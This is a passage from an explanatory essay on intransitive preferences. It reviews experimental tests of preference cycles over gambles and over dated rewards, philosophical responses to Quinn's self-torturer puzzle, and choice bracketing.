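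Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's eight participants. Six violated it, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. The participant with the striking percentages above violated 6 of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles. But the largest sum was 1.15, and a joint test of all the inequalities gave a p-value of 0.34, so sampling error could easily explain these violations.

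They also reanalysed more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Most of the human data sets pooled the answers of many participants, and only four of these 107 data sets violated the inequality significantly, about as many as chance would produce. This is weak evidence about individuals, though, because a few people with cyclic preferences would hardly affect the average.

Their own experiment is more informative. They recruited 18 students without any pre-test and had them choose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five. One set was Tversky's with larger prizes, another had gambles with equal average winnings, and the third offered prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting data sets, only 2 (about 4%) broke the triangle inequality significantly, slightly below the 5% expected by chance. But both came from the same student and had p-values below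 0.01, so that student may well have been an exception.

These results show that most people's choices fit a mixture of transitive rankings, but not that their preferences are transitive. As the table shows, some people with a permanent cycle would also pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would detect about 77% of violations, but they calculated this for choice patterns drawn at random from all those that violate the inequality. A mild cycle would be much harder to detect with 20 choices per pair.

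### Separating mistakes from changing preferences

The triangle inequality test also assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the person's rankings, as if Hannah could switch from her health ranking to her pleasure ranking between one question and the next. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, prefers a true-and-error model, in which a person has one set of preferences, transitive or not, throughout a block of questions and sometimes makes a mistake in reporting them. Her preferences can change between blocks.

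By asking every question twice in each block, researchers can estimate how often people make mistakes. If Hannah answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, she will contradict herself on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the repeats, so researchers can work backwards from her rate of contradictions to her rate of mistakes. Suppose she really ranks x above y above z. To seem to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, she must answer the first two questions correctly and get the third wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of the time. She will give that circle twice in one block only 0.081² = 0.7% of the time. If she does it much more often than that, her preferences in those blocks are probably cyclic.

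Meanwhile, Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had looked for cycles that arise in a different way. They designed sets of three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes. One set, in pounds, was X = (15, 15, 3), Y = (10, 10, 10) and Z = (27, 5, 5). Suppose Hannah prefers whichever of two gambles is more likely to give the higher prize:

- **X against Y:** X wins whenever it pays 15, which is two times in three.
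- **Y against Z:** Y wins whenever Z pays 5, which is also two times in three.
- **Z against X:** Z wins whenever it pays 27, and also when it pays 5 and X pays 3. The chance is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If this is a mistake, it comes from counting how often one gamble beats another without considering by how much, not from ignoring small differences. Someone who went by the average prize would rank Z first, then X, then Y.

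According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of answers and presented evidence that included violations of the triangle inequality. Birnbaum reanalysed the data in 2020 with his true-and-error model and still found significant violations of transitivity, but they didn't fit Butler and Pogrebna's explanation. Butler replied the same year, and he and Birnbaum still disagreed about whether the cycles were preferences or errors. Part of the dispute is whether to test how often people choose each option or which combinations of answers they give.

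Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, used the same design with far more repetition: participants answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that he found transitive preferences in most people, but that 7 of 22 had cyclic preferences at least part of the time. This is some of the best evidence that cycles exist, because repeating the questions gives a direct measure of mistakes. But the gambles were chosen to produce cycles, so cyclic preferences are probably much less common in ordinary choices.

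### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues instead use how long people take to choose as evidence. People generally choose faster when they have a strong preference, and make more mistakes when they like the options about equally. Slow choices are therefore more likely to be mistakes. If cycles came mostly from mistakes, they should usually include some slow choices.

To turn this into a test, they assume that Hannah's feeling in favour of x over y varies around an average, v(x,y). She chooses x when the feeling is positive and y when it is negative, and the stronger the feeling either way, the faster she chooses. She truly prefers x if the average is positive and y if it is negative. They put no other important restriction on how her feelings vary. Because v need not come from a utility function, her true preferences may be cyclic.

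Under these assumptions, she prefers x to y if x is ahead or level at every deadline. Take any time limit and count only the choices she made within it. If she chose x at least as often as y for every possible limit, and more often for some, then her average feeling must favour x. In symbols, let A(t) be the share of all occasions on which she picks x within time t, and B(t) the share on which she picks y within time t. The condition is

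A(t) ≥ B(t), whatever the deadline t.

The reason is that choices made before a deadline are those with feelings above a certain strength. Call the feeling on one occasion s and any strength m. The average feeling equals

∫₀^∞ [Pr(s > m) − Pr(s < −m)] dm,

which adds up, over all strengths, how much more often she feels at least that strongly for x than for y. If x is ahead or level at every deadline, no term in the sum is negative, so the average can't be negative either.

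Choice frequencies alone can be misleading. If Hannah picks y 60% of the time with a feeling of strength 1, and x 40% of the time with a feeling of strength 4, her average feeling favours x by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. She would also choose x faster, so x would be ahead at early deadlines and y at late ones. The test would then be inconclusive, which is better than wrongly concluding that she prefers y.

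The test also works for Hannah's three rankings. Suppose that each evening she values her first option at 2, her second at 1 and her third at 0. She then prefers films to bed by 1 on two evenings, and bed to films by 2 on the third. Her average preference between the two is zero, and her fastest choices are all for bed. So although she chooses films twice as often as bed, the test does not show that she prefers films, and it shows no cycle.

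Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, by Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people each made 960 choices. In the other, by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people in a brain scanner each chose 20 times between every pair of five gambles. The table gives averages across participants. A loop is any sequence of gambles that leads back to the first.

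| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for which the test could identify a preference | 56.67% | 77.00% |
| Loops for which it could identify every preference | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Share of those loops that were cyclic | 19.24% | 13.83% |

The share of cyclic loops ranged across individuals from 2% to 40% in the first experiment and from 0% to 50% in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these loops, whatever form the noise takes.

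### Two people in the scanner

They illustrate the test with two of Kalenscher's participants. The gambles ran from y1, a 29% chance of $500, to y5, a 41% chance of $400, in steps of 3 percentage points and $25. (These were experimental dollars, worth one euro cent each.)

| | Subject 26 | Subject 27 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | y1 over y2, 55% | y5 over y4, 65% |
| Second choice | y2 over y3, 80% | y4 over y3, 90% |
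| Third choice | y3 over y1, 60% | y3 over y5, 60% |
| Triangle sum | 0.55 + 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.95 | 0.65 + 0.90 − 0.40 = 1.15 |
| Is the more frequent choice ahead at every deadline? | Not for y3 against y1 | Yes, for all three pairs |
| Result | Inconclusive | Cyclic |

Both people violate weak stochastic transitivity, so both would count as intransitive under Tversky's criterion. Like Tversky's participants, Subject 26 chose the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance of winning when they were further apart. But the choices between y3 and y1 don't meet the response-time condition, and a mixture of transitive rankings could explain all three percentages. Subject 27 did the reverse, choosing the better chance between neighbouring gambles and the bigger prize between y3 and y5. The response times support all three of Subject 27's preferences.

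The two tests give the same result for these two people, but they can give different results for others. Someone who made each choice in a cycle 60% of the time would have a triangle sum of only 0.8, but the response-time test could still classify her preferences as cyclic.

### How far to trust the response-time test

Subject 27's triangle sum of 1.15 has a standard error of about 0.17, because there were only 20 choices per pair, so the true sum could easily be 1 or less. Sampling error also affects the response-time test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smooth each person's response times and then treat the resulting curves and percentages as exact, without testing whether a curve stays above zero by chance.

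With so few choices, chance alone can look like a preference. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 20 choices, and her response times are unrelated to the results. A simple calculation, without smoothing, shows that one option or the other will be ahead or level at every deadline about 35% of the time. The test would then show a preference she doesn't have. If this happened for all three pairs in a loop, the loop would be cyclic a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. For a loop of four options, the figure would be an eighth. So averages of 19% and 14% could, by themselves, be due to chance.

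Participants were clearly not choosing at random on every pair, since many of their choices were lopsided. But one pair with near-even choices is enough to produce a false cycle. Subject 27 chose y3 over y5 in 12 of 20 choices, and someone who very slightly preferred y5 would pass the test for preferring y3 about one time in six. The evidence would be more convincing if the same people repeated the same cycles in new sessions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that the overall share of cyclic loops was similar in the first and second halves of the sessions, but the loops may not have been the same ones.

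The kinds of cycle they found are better evidence against pure luck. Many of the most common ones were chains of small trades followed by one large trade back. In one loop from Kalenscher's experiment, people accepted a 3-point lower chance of winning for a prize $25 larger, three times in a row, and then gave up the extra $75 to get the 9 points back. Of the 18 people whose preferences the test could identify throughout this loop, 12 had the cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues picked out these loops after seeing the results, but Tversky had predicted the pattern decades earlier.

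The assumption about speed is also open to doubt. A slow choice might show a weak preference or harder thinking. Suppose Hannah usually grabs the bigger prize at once but, when she stops to think, chooses the better odds and is confident that she is right. The test would count her quick choices as her preference and her considered ones as noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite extensive evidence that easier choices are faster on average, but the test works only if this holds for each pair of options, even when a person's reasons change from one occasion to the next.

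The assumption that noise averages out to zero is even harder to check. If someone consistently misjudges a probability, her error doesn't average out, and the test counts it as part of her preference. In Tversky's experiment, a person who couldn't see the difference between two discs had good reason to take the bigger prize. She might have ranked the gambles transitively if she had known the exact odds.

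Inattention is a particular concern in the scanner experiment. In some pairs, one gamble was plainly better, and participants chose the worse one about 22% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no significant link between these choices and cyclic preferences, but with 30 participants they could have missed a moderate one. They argue that distracted people answer slowly, so distraction should make the test inconclusive. That is plausible for people who are daydreaming, but less so for people who are bored and answer quickly by a rule of thumb.

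Other analyses of the scanner data give a wide range of answers. Nicholas Brown and colleagues found that models allowing cycles best described 7 of the 30 participants, while Rob Ranyard and colleagues found that a version of Tversky's additive difference model fitted 14 of them well. Together with Birnbaum's experiment, these results make it likely that some people have cyclic preferences over gambles designed to produce them. They don't justify a precise estimate of how many people do, or the claim by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues that their evidence is conclusive.

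### How the options are laid out

Tversky expected cycles to depend on how the options are presented. If two political candidates debate one issue at a time, voters will tend to compare them on each issue and add up the results, which can lead to a cycle. If each candidate instead gives a speech covering every issue, voters will tend to form an overall view of each candidate, and choosing by those overall views can't lead to a cycle.

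*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) tests this idea in three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication. Each choice appeared on a single screen, and the analysis used the statistical approach that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Some participants still violated transitivity, but violations were far less common when the layout made it easier to combine all the features of one option. An earlier paper, *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes* (2023), likewise found more violations among students when information was grouped by feature than when the same information was grouped by option.

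The 2026 experiments also tested two rules of thumb that predict particular violations of the triangle inequality, and these rules explained the violations that occurred. A confusing layout could cause more mistakes, and unequal rates of mistakes can also break the triangle inequality, but random mistakes would not be expected to follow such a pattern.

Hannah's preferences might therefore run in a cycle when she reads about the three jobs in a table, with pay in one column and interest in another, but not when she reads a full description of each job in turn. The descriptions may reveal what she really wants, or they may have prompted her to form an overall score for each job that she didn't have before. In that case, different descriptions might have led her to a different ranking.

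## Cycles among rewards at different dates

A future reward has a size and a date, so choices between such rewards could form a cycle in the same way as choices between jobs. But none of the three discount functions can give Hannah cyclic preferences at any one moment, even though her present bias leads her to switch from preferring the report in the morning to preferring films at night.

### One number for each reward

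Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting all give each dated reward a single number, V, at a given moment. As with overall scores for jobs, a ranking by V can't form a cycle, because if V(a) > V(b) and V(b) > V(c), then V(a) > V(c). This holds however steeply or unevenly V falls with delay.

A circle appears only if we join rankings from different moments. Take Hannah's earlier choice between 8 units today, 10 tomorrow and 13 the day after, and let today be Monday. With β = 0.75 and δ = 1, she values them as follows:

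| When she is asked | 8 on Monday | 10 on Tuesday | 13 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 7.5 | 9.75 |
| Tuesday | (gone) | 10 | 9.75 |

On Monday she prefers the 13 to the 8, the 8 to the 10, and the 13 to the 10. On Tuesday she prefers the 10 to the 13. Monday's first two preferences and Tuesday's form a cycle, but her preferences are not cyclic on either day. She changed her mind between the two days, so she is time-inconsistent.

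She could produce the same circle in one sitting if she judged each pair from the date of its earlier reward. Asked on Monday about the 10 and the 13, she would imagine it was already Tuesday and pick the 10. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2014), in *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions*, suggest that some observed cycles come from shifts of this kind, and call these cycles only apparent. But if Hannah really holds all three preferences on Monday, they are cyclic, and the shifting viewpoint explains why. She no longer gives each reward a single value. She values the 13 at 13 × 0.75 = 9.75 in both comparisons, but in Monday's units when she compares it with the 8 and in Tuesday's units when she compares it with the 10, which she now counts in full.

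### Discounting by the gap

A real cycle is possible when the discount depends on the time between two rewards, and not only on how far each is from now. Suppose Hannah multiplies the later reward by 0.8 if it comes one week after the earlier one, and by 0.7 if it comes two weeks after. She can have 66 in week 1, 82 in week 2 or 100 in week 3.

- **66 against 82:** the 82 is worth 0.8 × 82 = 65.6 in week 1, so she prefers the 66.
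- **82 against 100:** the 100 is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 in week 2, so she prefers the 82.
- **66 against 100:** the 100 is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 in week 1, so she prefers the 100.

The cycle arises because two one-week gaps multiply value by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a single two-week gap multiplies it by 0.7. Discounting is subadditive when, as here, value falls less over an undivided wait than over the same wait split into parts, and superadditive when it falls more.

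With an ordinary discount function, the discounts over consecutive intervals always multiply to the discount over the full interval. If d(t) is the weight on a reward at time t, the discount between times s and t is d(t) ÷ d(s). Going from week 1 to week 2 and then to week 3 gives [d(2) ÷ d(1)] × [d(3) ÷ d(2)] = d(3) ÷ d(1), the discount for going straight from week 1 to week 3. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami also prove the converse, that if discounts always multiply in this way, they must have the form d(t) ÷ d(s).

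Hannah's rule ignores how far away the rewards are, so she will rank any two of them the same way next week as she does now. Her preferences are therefore cyclic but time-consistent. A present-biased person has transitive preferences that are time-inconsistent, so cycles and time inconsistency can each occur without the other.

In a questionnaire, this rule could easily look like hyperbolic discounting. Hannah gives up 20% of a reward's value to avoid a one-week wait and 30% to avoid a two-week wait, or about 16% a week. Her weekly rate falls as the wait grows, although she is no more impatient about this week than about any other. Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, ran three experiments to separate the two explanations. All three gave strong evidence of subadditive discounting and no evidence of declining impatience. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive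 versus hyperbolic discounting*, also found subadditivity when people named an amount that would make two rewards equally good. However, Enke and colleagues' questions about shrunken money produced a similar flattening without any waiting, so part of the effect may be an error in judging long delays.

### Cycles in people's choices

Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, looked for cycles directly. They offered people choices between pairs of rewards from a set of four, which were 7 Dutch guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. In the most common cycle, which is the same kind as Hannah's, people took the sooner amount in every neighbouring pair but preferred the 10 guilders to the 7. They found that exponential discounting with random variation could not explain the pattern of cycles. They proposed a version of Tversky's threshold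 rule, in which people take the larger amount if the difference in money is big enough and otherwise take the sooner one.

In *Discounting by Intervals*, Scholten and Read (2006) suspected that people would show the reverse cycle if the sums were large and the gaps short. They asked 120 students to choose between £500 in one week, £525 in two, £550 in three and £575 in four. Eighty-four students had no cycle. Twelve had superadditive cycles, in which they would wait one more week for an extra £25 each time but would not wait longer for a larger total. Five had subadditive cycles. Scholten and Read called the departure from chance significant, but its p-value was 0.06.

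Their second experiment measured the size of the effect. They adjusted hypothetical sums until each person was roughly indifferent between a sooner and a later one, and analysed the answers of 42 students. On average, the students wanted £679 in week 4 in place of £500 in week 1. When the students considered the same three weeks one at a time, their answers compounded to only £611. Any week-4 payment between these two figures could lead someone with these average values into a cycle, given suitable payments in weeks 2 and 3. The effect reversed over longer waits. The students' answers implied weekly discount rates of about 5.5% for one-week gaps, 7.8% for three-week gaps and 4.2% for a seventeen-week gap.

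To fit this rise and fall, Scholten and Read proposed the discounting-by-intervals model. The discount between dates s and t is

D(s, t) = [1 + a(t^τ − s^τ)^ρ]^(−b/a).

If τ is below 1, a gap of a given length has less effect when it is further away, as in hyperbolic discounting. If ρ is above 1, very short gaps have disproportionately little effect, which allows superadditivity. A positive a makes each extra week matter less once the gap is long. When all four parameters equal 1, the discount is 1 ÷ (1 + gap), which is the hyperbolic function with k = 1 applied to the wait between the rewards instead of the wait from now. A one-week gap halves a reward's value and a two-week gap cuts it to a third, but two one-week gaps taken separately cut it to a quarter.

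### Weighing money against time

The interval model compares dates directly but still values each sum of money separately. In *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs* (2010), Scholten and Read replaced it with a tradeoff model, in which people weigh how much more they will get against how much longer they must wait. Someone takes the later reward if

Q₁[v(larger sum) − v(smaller sum)] > Q₂[w(later date) − w(sooner date)],

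where v and w convert money and time into subjective amounts, and Q₁ and Q₂ give the weight of each difference. This is close to Tversky's additive difference model, with money and time as the two features. It allows cycles in either direction, depending on which differences seem too small to bother with.

They tested this by giving 205 people two sets of choices over one to four weeks. The amounts ran from $26.40 to $30.60 in one set and from $510 to $590.40 in the other, with nearly the same proportions. They expected a week to seem short beside the large sums and long beside the small ones.

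| People with at least one cycle of this kind | Small sums | Large sums |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | 29 | 17 |
| Superadditive | 25 | 44 |

The counts moved as they predicted, although the difference in subadditive cycles had a p-value of 0.06. But careless mistakes could produce the same shift. Suppose Hannah always prefers to wait, and presses the wrong button in one of her six choices. Three of the six possible slips create a cycle, always a superadditive one, in which she waits over the short gaps but not over a longer one. If she never wants to wait, any cycle created by a single slip is subadditive. In this study, the share of people who took the sooner reward was on average 38 percentage points lower for large sums than for small ones. So we would expect more superadditive cycles with large sums and more subadditive ones with small sums even if everyone's preferences were transitive.

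Another of Scholten and Read's results is harder to explain as mistakes. Of about 200 people, 60% preferred $100 in 19 months to $118 in 22 months, but only 38% preferred $100 in 16 months to $136 in 22 months. Someone who won't wait three months for an extra $18 in the first choice should also prefer $100 in 16 months to $118 in 19, if she is at least as impatient about nearer dates. She should also prefer $118 in 19 months to $136 in 22, if another $18 matters no more to her when she already has $118 coming. By transitivity, she should then prefer $100 in 16 months to $136 in 22. Yet 55 people took the sooner reward in the first choice and the later one in the second, while only 12 did the opposite. If mistakes were equally likely in both questions, they would move both percentages towards 50% but could not move either past it.

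This is good evidence against standard discounting but indirect evidence of cycles, because Scholten and Read inferred the middle comparisons from assumptions about impatience and money. A person with unusual attitudes to waiting or money could make both choices and still have transitive preferences.

### Rewards that seem alike

Jonathan Leland and Ariel Rubinstein proposed a simpler process, which Stevens sets out as a decision tree in *Intertemporal similarity*. A person judges whether the two amounts are similar and whether the two delays are similar. If only the amounts are similar, she takes the sooner reward. If only the delays are similar, she takes the larger one. If both or neither are similar, she chooses at random in Leland's version, while Rubinstein doesn't specify the criterion.

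This process can reproduce the cycle with guilders. If Hannah regards 7 and 8 guilders as about the same, and likewise 8 and 9, and 9 and 10, she takes the sooner amount each time. The differences in amount and delay between 7 guilders in one week and 10 in seven weeks are both too large to ignore, so she needs another criterion. If she then discounts in the ordinary way and finds the 10 worth waiting for, her preferences form a cycle.

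Stevens tested whether people choose like this. In his first experiment, 64 people chose between payments of up to €20 at delays of up to 85 days, knowing that one of their choices would determine what they received. They then judged which amounts and which delays were similar. Across three experiments, the models that best predicted choices used these judgements first and discounting only when the judgements did not determine a choice. These results support the idea that people choose this way, though doing so produces cycles only over some sets of rewards.

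Adriani and Sonderegger (2014), in *Evolution of similarity judgements in intertemporal choice*, offer a reason why people might treat different dates as alike. In their model, telling two dates or two prizes apart takes brainpower, so evolution provides the ability only where a wrong choice would do enough harm. Distant dates are the first to become indistinguishable, because the harm from a mistake about them is small when discounted to the present. This can produce cycles, as well as reversals like Hannah's. In such a reversal, the person makes her mistake when she plans to wait for the larger reward, because she can't see how much longer the wait is. When the sooner reward is close, she sees the difference and chooses correctly. The model shows that a patient plan need not be the more accurate expression of what is good for her, but it doesn't show that Hannah is right to watch films,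 because it assumes that imprecise perception is the only source of error.

### When people answer repeatedly

In most of these studies, participants answered each question once, and many of the studies pooled the answers of different people. The psychologist Junyi Dai instead had individuals repeatedly face the same choices between dated rewards. His 2014 dissertation, *Using Test of Intransitivity to Compare Competing Static and Dynamic Models*, found that most participants satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. A later Bayesian analysis of repeated choices found that violations of this condition, and of two stricter versions, were rare.

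Scholten (2017), in *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference*, replied that a scarcity of cycles does not count against the tradeoff model, which allows cycles but does not require them. Hannah's three rewards show how easily a test could miss a cycle. With 66 in week 1 and 100 in week 3, the middle reward must be between 80 and 82.5 for her preferences to form a cycle. If a researcher offered her 85 instead, the same rule would give her transitive preferences, with 85 preferred to 100, 100 to 66, and 85 to 66.

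Scholten is right about the logic, but if the model fits people with and without cycles, it needs support from other evidence, such as the effect of dividing a wait into parts. Dai's result is still the better guide to how often cycles occur among the rewards he used.

Cycles may be more common over longer delays. In *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, Li and Loomes (2022) asked people to choose between £1,600 in 18 months and £2,500 in five years. People also chose between each of these payments and immediate sums from £400 to £1,400. They made each choice four times, and all the payments were hypothetical. From these choices, Li and Loomes estimated the immediate sum that each person found as good as each later payment.

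Of the 102 people analysed, 70 usually chose the £1,600 over the £2,500, but 38 of those 70 put a higher immediate value on the £2,500. If offered an immediate sum between their two values, these 38 would tend to choose the £2,500 over the cash, the cash over the £1,600, and the £1,600 over the £2,500. Only 2 of the 20 people who usually chose the £2,500 showed the opposite pattern. Ignoring differences of £25 or less between the two values reduced the counts from 38 and 2 to 29 and 1.

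An influential 1990 study by Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman had attributed only about 15% of such reversals to cycles. Li and Loomes argue that its method missed many cycles. The study used a single preset cash sum for each pair, and analysed only the 104 of the 296 reversals in which that sum fell between the values people had stated. People tend to state higher values than their choices imply, so the preset sum was often too high to reveal a cycle.

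Li and Loomes used only one pair of later payments, and a mixture of transitive rankings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. But mistakes alone can't easily explain the direction of the result. People took the sooner payment over each part of the five years and the later one over the whole, which is the same direction as the guilder cycle. Present bias can't explain this, because it would reduce the immediate value of both later payments by the same proportion, and the one a person preferred in the direct choice would still have the higher value.

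## How the timeframe of a decision changes the preference

Li and Loomes's participants made one choice about a five-year wait as a whole and a different choice about its parts. Similarly, a smoker may always prefer smoking the next cigarette to skipping it, but still prefer never smoking to a lifetime of smoking. Present bias could explain this, since the pleasure comes now and the illness much later. But she could have the same preferences without present bias, because one cigarette does almost no harm and a hundred thousand do a great deal. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes the same temptation at a doughnut shop on his way to the train. However many doughnuts he has already eaten, one more will make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank account.

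### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) illustrates this problem with a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference between them. At the start of each week he can try out all the settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then stay there or receive $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never move back down. At setting 1000 he would be in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to have the device switched off.

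His preferences form a very long cycle:

- He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, because he feels the same and has $10,000 more.
- For the same reason, he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1000 over 999.
- He prefers setting 0 to setting 1000, because no fortune would make up for a life of agony.

If his preferences were transitive, preferring setting 2 to setting 1 and 1 to 0 would mean preferring 2 to 0. Since he also prefers 3 to 2, he would prefer 3 to 0, and after 997 more such steps he would prefer 1000 to 0. He could list all these preferences before touching the dial, and none of them changes as the weeks pass, so he isn't time-inconsistent.

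Most people agree that he should turn the dial up for a while and stop before the pain gets bad. It is hard to explain why, because wherever he stops, he would prefer to be one setting higher. If he always acts on that preference, he will end up at 1000.

### Whether every step can be harmless

One response is that Quinn has described an impossible situation. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) that the man should keep a record of how each setting feels. Voorhoeve and Binmore develop the idea in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2005). Suppose he tries the settings many times and describes each as "no discomfort", "slight discomfort", "great pain" and so on. His answers may vary, so each setting has a distribution of answers. If every setting had the same distribution as the one before it, setting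 1000 would have the same distribution as setting 0, and it plainly doesn't. So at least one step must change how he feels.

The difference may be small. In one of Voorhoeve and Binmore's examples, the self-torturer feels no discomfort 82% of the time at setting 10 and 81% of the time at setting 11. He could easily miss this when he switches between the two. But the difference gives him something to weigh against the $10,000, and it means his claim that he never feels worse is false.

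Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, not how often he would use a certain word. They also point out that the puzzle doesn't need imperceptible steps. Most people would accept a slight increase in pain for a large sum, and slight increases can still add up to agony. The second reply seems better, since a man who will wear the device for life has good reason to care how often it hurts.

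Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that slight increases can produce a cycle, but think the self-torturer compares the settings wrongly. He treats two similar levels of pain as equal and decides by the money, just as Tversky's participants ignored small differences in the odds. He could instead compare every setting with setting 0 and ask how much money would make him indifferent between the two. He might need $60,000 to give up a move to setting 11, but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, so setting 11 ranks higher. Because this method gives each setting a number, it always produces a ranking, so it can't show that he had one before he used it.

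Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* also defends the standard theory. It compares the puzzle to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Most philosophers conclude that some grain does make the difference, although it may be unknowable or indeterminate which. Elson says the same about the dial. In his model, each step is worth 5 units of money, and the pain at setting x is as bad as losing about 1.333ˣ units. The man's net benefit is 31.7 units at setting 9, 32.3 at setting 10 and 31.4 at setting 11, so he should stop at 10. A real person's preferences are less exact, so there is a range of settings in which none is clearly the best, and he should pick any of them.

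Elson's model shows that a person who likes money and dislikes pain can have an ordinary ranking of the settings, but it assumes that each setting has a total value, so it doesn't show that the self-torturer has such a ranking. Elson also admits that if the steps were imperceptible, every view would face a problem, since it is hard to see why anyone should give up $10,000 to avoid a pain he can't feel.

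Tenenbaum and Raffman have another objection to any view that puts the mistake in a single step. They imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at one of the later settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse, and he knows they will never ask again. Accepting seems reasonable. But if the corresponding step on the dial is a mistake, accepting must be a mistake too, because the pain and the money are the same. A defender of the standard theory has to say Barry should refuse. That is less absurd if the harm is perceptible and permanent, since slightly worse pain every day for the rest of his life might well outweigh $100,000.

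Tenenbaum and Raffman also argue that the puzzle can arise without any gradual increase in harm. Suppose every cigarette gives a smoker the same pleasure and has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, so each choice is identical. If a cigarette gives her 1 unit of pleasure and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an illness that does 50,000 units of harm, its expected harm is 0.5 units and she should smoke every cigarette she is offered. If the illness does 150,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 1.5 units and she should never smoke. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is perfectly sensible to smoke a few and then quit, but the standard theory never supports this when the choices are identical. With real cigarettes, the choices differ. The first few satisfy her curiosity, and each one makes the next harder to refuse, so the standard theory can support stopping early.

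### Accepting the preferences and changing the theory

Other philosophers accept that the self-torturer can reasonably prefer the next setting every time, and conclude that he shouldn't always act on his preferences. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it unless he learns something new. Michael Bratman reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the man would later regret. If he abandons a plan to stop at setting 25, he will probably abandon any later plan too, and end up in agony.

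Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this prediction. Someone who plans to stop at 25 may go on to 26 and stop there, with more money and no noticeable extra pain, and it is hard to say what he did wrong. White objects more fundamentally that a man who makes no plan, assumes he will stop in time, and goes all the way to 1000 has broken no plan but has clearly been irrational. Failing to plan was not his main mistake, because he could have avoided that mistake by stopping at a reasonable setting without a plan. White therefore proposes judging the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to adopt, whether or not he adopted one.

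Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution relies on what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. To finish one, Hannah must spend many hours writing, but no particular minute is ever necessary. Buying milk on the way home past seven shops is different, because if she passes the first six, she must stop at the seventh. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Because she has the project, Hannah may rationally work on it at a given moment even if she would rather do something else and skipping that moment would do no harm. Similarly, the self-torturer's project of living a relatively pain-free life permits him to stop, and he is rational if he does so at an acceptable point.

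*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that avoiding pain is a matter of degree. People want less pain, not just to stay within a vague limit, and they want a better book, not just one that is good enough. If so, each step leaves the self-torturer with a little less of what he wants, and he has something to weigh each time. Tenenbaum and Raffman's view also gives him little help in the middle of the series. It requires him to stop somewhere but permits him to stop or continue at each setting.

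According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chrisoula Andreou holds that rationality also depends on how a person appraises each option, not only on which of two options he prefers. He may find setting 50 acceptable and setting 1000 unacceptable, even though both belong to the same cycle of preferences. This explains why he must not end up at 1000. But "acceptable" has no sharp boundary either. At the last setting he is confident he can accept, he still prefers the next one, and he can hardly believe that one imperceptible step will make his life unacceptable.

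Of these views, White's most convincingly explains what goes wrong when someone drifts to 1000 without a plan. Voorhoeve and Binmore's argument is persuasive if the steps are supposed to make no difference to how the self-torturer feels, but if each step adds slight pain, he could know all the facts and still have cyclic preferences. None of these philosophers thinks that he should simply follow his preference between neighbouring settings. Tenenbaum and Raffman illustrate why with a self-torturer who forgets each step after taking it, blames the pain on an accident and expects no further offers. He also ends up in agony, but each of his choices seems reasonable given what he knew. The ordinary self-torturer knows that each choice is one of a thousand, so he could have considered them together.

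### One choice at a time or many together

Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) name this difference in *Choice Bracketing*. A person brackets narrowly if she makes each choice in isolation, and broadly if she assesses the consequences of all her choices together. They argue that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices, because it lets people take every consequence into account, but that people often bracket narrowly even when they could bracket broadly.

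Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1981. They asked people to make two choices, knowing that both would count:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

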